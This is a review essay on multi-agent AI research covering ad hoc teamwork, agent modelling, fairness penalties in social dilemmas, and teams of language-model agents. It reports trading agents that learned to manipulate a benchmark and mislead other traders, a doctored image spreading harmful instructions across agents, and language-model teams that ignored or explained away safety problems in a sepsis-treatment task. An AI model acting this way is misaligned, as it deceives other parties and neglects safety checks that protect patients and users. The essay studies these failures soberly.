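Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make failures more likely. One is the instability that arises when agents keep adapting to one another, which is close to the non-stationarity that the Edinburgh group studied at length. The group's work has much less bearing on others, such as security. The 2025 report describes a simulation in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The Edinburgh experiments did not include attackers of this kind. An agent built to adapt to strangers may even be more exposed to such attacks, because anyone who understands how it adapts can use that knowledge to steer it.

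### Prediction can help or harm

A game from Dafoe and colleagues illustrates the case for agent modelling as a cooperative skill. Two researchers each choose between topics C and D. The first is happy with either topic as long as they work together. The second prefers C whatever the first does.

| | Second chooses C | Second chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| First chooses C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| First chooses D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

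Suppose the first researcher knows nothing about the second and thinks both choices equally likely. C is then worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 and D is worth 0.5, so the first chooses D. The second chooses C, so the first gets 0 and the second gets 0.5, whereas both would have got 1 if the first had also chosen C. The first would have done so if the second had seemed more than about 52% likely to choose C. In this example, a slightly better prediction makes both better off without either becoming kinder.

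Prediction alone is not always enough for cooperation. In the stag hunt, each hunter can know the other's payoffs and still not know whether the other will risk hunting stag. Further reasoning can also prevent cooperation. At the exhibition, HBA always had a reason to defect in the last of the 20 rounds. If both players reason this way, cooperation in round 19 cannot earn a reward in round 20, so they defect in round 19 as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect from the start.

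A counterargument is that a good model of someone can also be used to exploit them. Dafoe and colleagues themselves note that coercion works better when the aggressor understands the target's weaknesses. With HBA, a more accurate model can be enough to turn cooperation into exploitation. In the earlier example of the endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, uncertainty kept the learner cooperating with a partner that would never have punished it for defecting, and each got a return of 30. With an accurate model of this partner, the learner would defect forever and get 50, while the partner would get 0, reducing their combined return from 60 to 50.

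Learning agents outside Edinburgh have found strategies of this kind. Hammond and colleagues describe a trading agent that was trained only to maximise profit and learned to mislead other traders by manipulating a financial benchmark. In another experiment, an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel.

The fault lies in the learner's objective. If the learner valued its partner's return as much as its own, it would compare 60 with 50 and keep cooperating, using the same accurate model. But someone has to choose that objective, and a company that builds an agent to negotiate for it has little reason to give the other side's profit equal weight.

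Another reply is that targets can protect themselves. If the partner would punish defection forever, a learner that knows this will cooperate, because it earns 30 by cooperating and 14 by defecting. Such a partner benefits from being predictable. But an agent designed only to help, as most ad hoc teammates are, resembles the partner that always cooperates. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test for wrong models doesn't protect that partner either, because a partner that behaves exactly as the learner predicts will pass the test.

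Dafoe and colleagues offer a more general defence. They argue that when everyone gets better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train remain evenly matched, whereas gains in cooperation add up. They also point to history, in which larger cooperative groups have tended to do better than small predatory ones. They call this a hypothesis and restrict it to large, widely shared improvements.

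That restriction matters a great deal because a person who meets an agent trained on millions of interactions has not had comparable practice, so the agent's advantage is not offset. The chess comparison suits two companies with similar systems better than a company and its customer. The agenda's practical suggestion that researchers could favour abilities that help cooperation more than coercion is more convincing. Cheap talk is one candidate, since an agent can ignore messages that do not benefit it. Predicting others is a weaker candidate because the target cannot easily opt out.

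### Fairness between unequal agents

One remedy for a problematic objective is to change what agents are rewarded for. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) studied agents that receive an extra penalty when rewards are unfairly divided. Alper Demir was at Edinburgh and Izmir University of Economics in Turkey, and Hüseyin Aydın was at Middle East Technical University and Utrecht. Their colleagues Kale-ab Tessera and David Abel were at Edinburgh, and Albrecht was at DeepFlow.

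The setting is a sequential social dilemma, in which agents act over many steps and selfish behaviour benefits the individual but hurts the group. Earlier methods treated unequal rewards as a sign that someone had behaved selfishly, which is reasonable when all agents are alike. Demir and colleagues show why this fails when agents differ, using a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to every sentence.

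| | Second stays silent | Second betrays |
|---|---|---|
| First stays silent | 1 and 6 years | 3 and 5 years |
| First betrays | 0 and 8 years | 2 and 7 years |

If the second prisoner betrays a silent partner, the betrayer gets five years and the victim gets three. A method that compares raw prison sentences would treat the betrayer as the one who suffered unfairly.

Enforcing equality can then reward bad behaviour. One of the earlier methods, social value orientation, computes an angle from the ratio of the others' average recent reward to the agent's own. Equal rewards give 45 degrees, and the method penalises the agent for any difference from that target. Suppose two agents pick apples equally often, but one earns 0.5 per apple and the other 1.5. If their recent rewards are 1 and 3, the poorer agent's angle is about 72 degrees. It is penalised although neither agent has done anything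 wrong, and it can reduce the penalty by stopping the richer agent from picking apples.

#### Three corrections

The first correction judges each agent on its own scale. It replaces the recent reward e with

(e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

where e_min and e_max are the lowest and highest values the agent has had so far. On this scale the betraying prisoner scores 1 and the silent one 0, which puts the blame in the right place.

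The second correction gives agents with more influence a stronger social penalty, on the principle that those who can do more harm should meet a higher standard. The third removes the need to know everyone's rewards all the time. Each agent keeps an estimate of how well every other agent is doing, which it updates when that agent is in view. Otherwise, it copies the most recent estimate held by an agent it can see.

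The researchers applied all three corrections to social value orientation and to another method, inequity aversion, which penalises an agent separately for having less and for having more than others. They tested the corrected methods in two simulated worlds, with ten training runs for each method.

In Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours. An agent gains reward from any coin it takes, but when it takes one of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses twice the value of one of its own coins. Agents with no social penalty took every coin they could and ended with an average return of about zero, because the losses cancelled the gains. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation when one agent earned more per coin. With the corrections, both agents learned to collect only their own colour.

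In Harvest, ten agents pick apples, which grow back only if enough others remain nearby. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. Half the agents earned 0.5 per apple and half earned 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low earners stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Under social value orientation, both groups fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game. The researchers concluded that the low earners were targeting the high earners, which the penalty encouraged. The corrected methods removed this gap and kept the apples growing for longer.

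The corrections also helped when agents had different abilities, for example when half of them had a wider beam. But the experiments tested the three corrections together, so they do not show how much each contributed. The researchers set the weights in the second correction by hand, using 12 for the high earner and 4 for the low earner in Coins with inequity aversion. They suggest that agents could learn such weights during training.

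The third correction assumes that agents report honestly how well they and others are doing. In a real conflict of interest, an agent could understate how well it is doing. In each experiment, a single designer also chose one method for all the agents. Hammond and colleagues doubt that changing agents' objectives will help much when independent, self-interested companies build the agents. *Fairness over Equality* is therefore good evidence that equality is a poor target for unequal agents under common control, but it doesn't show that rival owners would adopt a better one.

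### Agents built on language models

Since leaving Edinburgh, Albrecht has co-written several papers on agents built on language models. Some report experiments and others only propose research.

In the Manager Agent study, Masters and colleagues, who were all at DeepFlow, propose an AI manager that breaks a large goal into tasks, assigns them to people and AI workers, tracks their progress and changes the plan when something goes wrong. A person sets the goals and supervises, but no longer approves most individual decisions. The researchers describe the problem as ad hoc teamwork because the manager may have no prior information about its workers. They also assume that each worker follows one of a set of possible policies, an idea borrowed from the stochastic Bayesian game.

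In their simulator, managers based on GPT-5 handled 20 workflows. They could reach the goal, respect the constraints or finish quickly, but could not reliably do all three together. This matters for safety as well as practical use, because the constraints may include legal rules that a manager should never break to save time. The result covers one 2025 model in simulation, and later models might do better. The wider claim that such managers would free people for strategic work remains a proposal.

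Two other projects concern how people can check and direct agents. In the abstracts in the group's *Publications*, Charlie Masters, Marta Grześkiewicz and Albrecht describe ARCANE, which turns a user's preferences into a weighted list of criteria in ordinary language. The user can read and change the list without retraining the agent. Balint Gyevnar and colleagues, including Albrecht, describe AXIS, in which a language model explains the behaviour of simulated vehicles after querying a simulator about, for example, what would have happened without another car. Across ten driving scenarios, these explanations raised perceived correctness by at least 7.7% for all five language models tested and improved predictions of a vehicle's goal by 23% for four of them. The judge was another language model, so the evaluation does not establish that people would understand the vehicles better.

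The remaining two are position papers with no new experiments. Both appeared after Albrecht had left Edinburgh, and the group's list gives no affiliations for either paper. In *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, presented at a 2026 workshop, Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025) call for researchers to study unethical group behaviour through mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to computations inside it. They argue that rewriting prompts or having agents debate one another changes what a group does without revealing why it failed, so the fix may fail in new conditions. They propose testing ethical behaviour in single agents, in their interactions and across the whole system, then making small, targeted changes to the models. They acknowledge that such analysis is demanding for large groups and that findings may not carry over from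 one kind of system to another.

The other, by Dey and colleagues in *Science Robotics*, is about large pre-trained models that control robots. They want such models to learn with people and other robots instead of treating the robot as a lone worker. Besides the memory for trust and the adaptation to norms, their requirements include partner modelling, communication, prior knowledge about interaction and skills that robots can recombine. Partner modelling comes directly from the Edinburgh programme. The researchers include it because they judge that it will matter, and nobody has yet shown that a robot with all six features is safer.

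### Teams that are less careful than their members

Researchers outside Edinburgh have measured how teams of language models behave. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. They work at Harvard, the Constellation Institute and Anthropic, which made the five models they tested.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. There were 28 cases among the 100 test patients, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 patients, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between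 the two goals.

The teams chose less safely than single agents. Programs produced by a team running Anthropic's Mythos Preview model caught a share of the cases about 59 percentage points lower than those produced by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so neither a model's general ability nor its behaviour on one task predicts how a team of copies will behave on another.

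Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. A project manager gave each of eight programmers one part of the job. Agents in teams tested whether the finished program was safe less often, and when they noticed a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. The researchers used another language model to find these behaviours in the transcripts, so the explanation depends partly on how accurately that model identified them.

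Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two models. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent allowed to change any part of the program. Giving every agent that freedom could create other dangers, because agents that exceed their instructions can also do harm.

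The Edinburgh benchmarks could hardly have revealed this failure, because their agents share a reward and any mistake that lowers it hurts them all. A language-model agent works from a written job description, and it may do that job as described while the whole project goes wrong. For these agents, knowing what a teammate will do is less useful than knowing who must act when a problem isn't covered by anyone's job description.

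Cooperation can also be harder when agents serve different users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, 2026) compared a single coordinator for several users with a separate agent for each user. Across four environments, the separate agents often did worse, though the size and direction of the difference varied with the model and the setting. Some agents gradually stopped participating or left work unfinished. Some users' requests never reached the agent that needed them, or had no effect on it. A team lead could restore performance in controlled tests, but researchers who share a computing budget, or personal assistants booking a group trip, may not have one. Groups without a lead are closer to the original ad hoc teamwork problem than a managed team of identical agents is.

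### What carries over from small games

Some lessons from the small games have already reappeared in language models. The driving test confirmed that competent agents can fail together when their conventions are incompatible. Identical agents also need some way to take different roles. In the three-agent game that Wang and colleagues used, two copies of a policy that always chose 1 could never win.

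*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which groups running on five different models left capacity unused. Nine agents could each send a request to service A, send one to service B or wait. A group completed all eight available jobs if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. If all nine agents choose independently with the same probabilities, they can complete at most 7.40 jobs on average, because too many will sometimes pick the same service.

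The researchers then gave each of the nine agents a random number. The groups lost less capacity when the numbers were all different than when they were all the same, which left the agents no basis for splitting up. With two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both cases, so the improvement came from which agents chose which service. In the Edinburgh work on parameter sharing, agents also get identity numbers so that they can act differently from one another. This similarity is encouraging, but it concerns how agents divide work, not how they adapt to an unfamiliar partner.

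There is much less evidence for the central Edinburgh ideas. In principle, the theory of types applies unchanged to language models, because a language model with fixed instructions can itself be a type. Masters and colleagues think a list of possible policies is reasonable for AI workers whose behaviour the designer understands well. Hammond and colleagues add that agents derived from the same underlying model may reason about one another more easily.

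In practice, the learner would also need to guess the partner's instructions, which the partner's owner may keep secret. Two copies of one model are different types if one is told to split costs fairly and the other to put saving its user money above all else, but they may act alike until they have to split a cost. None of the language-model studies described here tests HBA's beliefs, or the statistical test for wrong models, on partners like these.

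The same gap exists for training partners. BRDiv and ROTATE generate partners that demand different responses, but in simulated kitchens and grids where agents have only a handful of actions. *The Collaboration Gap* does pair language models that have no agreed way of working together. A closer test would train an agent with partners from some developers, pair it with agents from others, and record harm to bystanders as well as the team's score. In mixed-motive settings, GovSim's fishery and pasture pose much the same dilemma as Harvest, so researchers could already use them to check whether judging each unequal agent on its own scale stops language models from attacking those that are better off.
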